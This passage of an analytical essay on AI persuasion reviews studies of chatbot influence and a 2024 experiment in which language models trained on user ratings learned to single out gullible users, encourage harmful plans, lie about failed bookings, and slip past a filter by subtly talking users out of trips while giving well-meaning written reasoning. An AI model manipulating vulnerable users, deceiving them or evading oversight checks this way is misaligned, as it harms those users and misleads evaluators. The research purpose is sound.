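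Most accounts treat giving people many reasons as counsel. If manipulation is defined by its aim, broadly enough to include every attempt to change a decision, all of these conversations were manipulative, including those with the debaters. If it is defined as influence that bypasses reason, it is less clear whether they were. Participants read the arguments and replied to them, but Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that long messages arriving at once may have left people less opportunity to think of objections. They also point out that opinions formed with little scrutiny usually fade faster, and that the proportion of the AI's effect that lasted was at least as large as for human persuaders. This counts somewhat against the idea that the AI simply overwhelmed people.

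It also doesn't follow that the AI's influence was acceptable. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. There was almost no correlation (0.05, where 1 is perfect) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and whether participants thought their partner had lied. A model that makes up facts could therefore have the same 14-point effect as one that checks its claims, and the people it misled would rarely notice.

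The experiment doesn't measure whether a conversation moves people closer to the opinion they would endorse with full information and enough time, which is what Tarsney's test considers. Suppose two participants each start at 40 and move to 54 after talking to an AI, so the experiment records a shift of 14 points for both. With full information and enough time, one would settle at 70 and the other at 30. The conversation therefore moved the first participant 14 points closer to the opinion she would endorse and the second 14 points further away.

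The same difficulty arises in measuring behaviour. In another study, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. An AI that gave them facts about what donations achieve raised about 15 pence more per person than fundraisers from a firm that had worked for the charity for years. The amount raised doesn't show whether this was manipulation, which depends on whether the facts were fair and whether people would approve of their donations on reflection.

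In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) define manipulation by AI as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. They asked 488 people to seek advice from a language model with a harmful hidden objective. Some used a chat window called DISARM, which labelled and explained the model's manipulative tactics and revealed its objective. People who saw these warnings shifted 78% less towards the model's objective than those who did not.

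This supports the view that manipulation of this kind depends largely on concealment. About a fifth of the effect remained after the warnings, which also fits Klenk's view that manipulation can be open, though some of that remainder may date from before the first warning appeared. The experiment does not show that DISARM helps people tell manipulation from good advice, because every participant had a manipulative adviser, and a warning that an adviser is manipulative gives people reason to distrust everything it tells them, including good advice.

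People also seem to need fairly specific information. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Together with the DISARM result, this suggests that knowing an AI's tactics and objective matters more than knowing that an AI is involved, although the two experiments differed in many other ways.

### Harm that an average conceals

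The effects described so far are averages, but a model may treat different people very differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. In one setting, users wanted a therapist's approval for something harmful, such as taking drugs. In another, a ticket booking failed and the user did not see the error.

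When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the models learned it within a few rounds of training. They encouraged drug use and theft, and claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by letting only some users reward harmful encouragement. The background notes for these users implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up only 2% of all users, the model learned to recognise them from the notes and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

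An average effect would hide this almost completely. Suppose the model's advice is worth 1 to each ordinary user and −40 to each of the 2% who are vulnerable. The average is 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 40 = 0.18, so the model appears to help people. A small test may miss the problem, since a random sample of 100 users has a 13% chance of containing no vulnerable ones. A larger sample helps only if the evaluators know which users to examine separately. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 49 subgroups and found a significant advantage for AI in 45 of them, but those subgroups were based on characteristics they had thought to measure.

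Non-obstruction checks every goal separately, so gains for other goals can't hide one ruined goal in fifty. That would not be enough here either, because the vulnerable users may have had the same goals as everyone else. They differed in how they responded to the chatbot, which in Turner's terms is a difference in pol. An evaluator would have to repeat the test for each kind of person as well as for each goal.

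Standard tests of flattery and toxic language did not reveal the problem. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original. Adding safety examples to the training data, even when they made up 75% of it, did little to reduce harmful advice in the therapy setting. It did improve the test scores, so a developer who relied on them would have thought the safety examples had worked.

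The researchers also used another model to remove conversations that looked harmful before each round of training. In the booking setting, this stopped the trained model from lying about failed bookings. Instead, it began to talk users out of their trips, for example by casting doubt on the weather at their destination, which was harder to detect than lying. This is an example of the nearest unblocked strategy problem in a real language model.

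The experiment also bears on intention. When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, even as it described plans to mislead her. The model's behaviour casts doubt on that justification, because it gave opposite advice to users who were identical except for the traits that predicted their ratings. An evaluator who relied only on the written reasoning might conclude that the model meant well. Williams and colleagues warn that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answers.

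The users in these experiments were language models, and the researchers designed the settings so that bad behaviour would be rewarded. The results therefore show that training on user feedback can produce such behaviour, but not how often it does. Similar behaviour appeared in larger models, up to 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues also cite work from the same period in which training on people's judgments led models to mislead them about whether answers to factual and programming questions were correct. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made it excessively flattering. The company later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the safeguards against this. The model flattered users in general, so this case does not show that a commercial model has learned to single out vulnerable users.

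A companion provision to Article 5(1)(a) protects some such groups by banning the exploitation of vulnerabilities that arise from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Parliament's 2023 draft also mentioned personality traits, and Franklin and colleagues wanted to add suggestibility. The gullible users in the therapy setting could be of any age or income, so the current provision might not cover them.

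### Other goals and slow changes

Non-obstruction also depends on how people would fare with goals they do not have, but in an experiment researchers observe each participant once, with the goals she already has. Random assignment lets them estimate what a group would have done without the AI, but it does not show what the same people would have done with different goals.

Researchers could partly test both non-obstruction and dependence on people's goals by giving participants goals, without deciding which sales techniques are manipulative. In a simulated shoe shop, they might pay some people for leaving with blue shoes and others for leaving with red or green ones, then compare each group's earnings with and without an AI assistant. An assistant that sold everyone blue shoes would fail. But the test would cover only the goals on the researchers' list, and Carey and Everitt's chatbots show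 how easily a short list misses a failure. Payment also fixes what people want for the length of the experiment, so the method cannot measure influence on the goals themselves.

Another difficulty is that measured effects can change over time. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. There was no detectable difference in donations after about four and a half months. These figures are reassuring about the effects of a single conversation.

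People who use chatbots have many conversations, though, and these studies did not measure how the effects combine. Twelve conversations would move someone by about 23 points if each left a separate lasting effect of 1.9 points, but by only about 2 points if each renewed the same effect. The follow-up is compatible with either possibility. The conversations also concerned particular policies, and a person can change her mind about a policy without changing her deeper values.

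A longer study could track values directly, but it would need a comparison group that did not use AI, or used a different system, for months or years. Members of that group would still read articles and talk to friends influenced by AI. If a whole society's norms moved together, as in Byrnes's example of machines that manage people's moods, the two groups might end up with the same values, and the study would show no effect.
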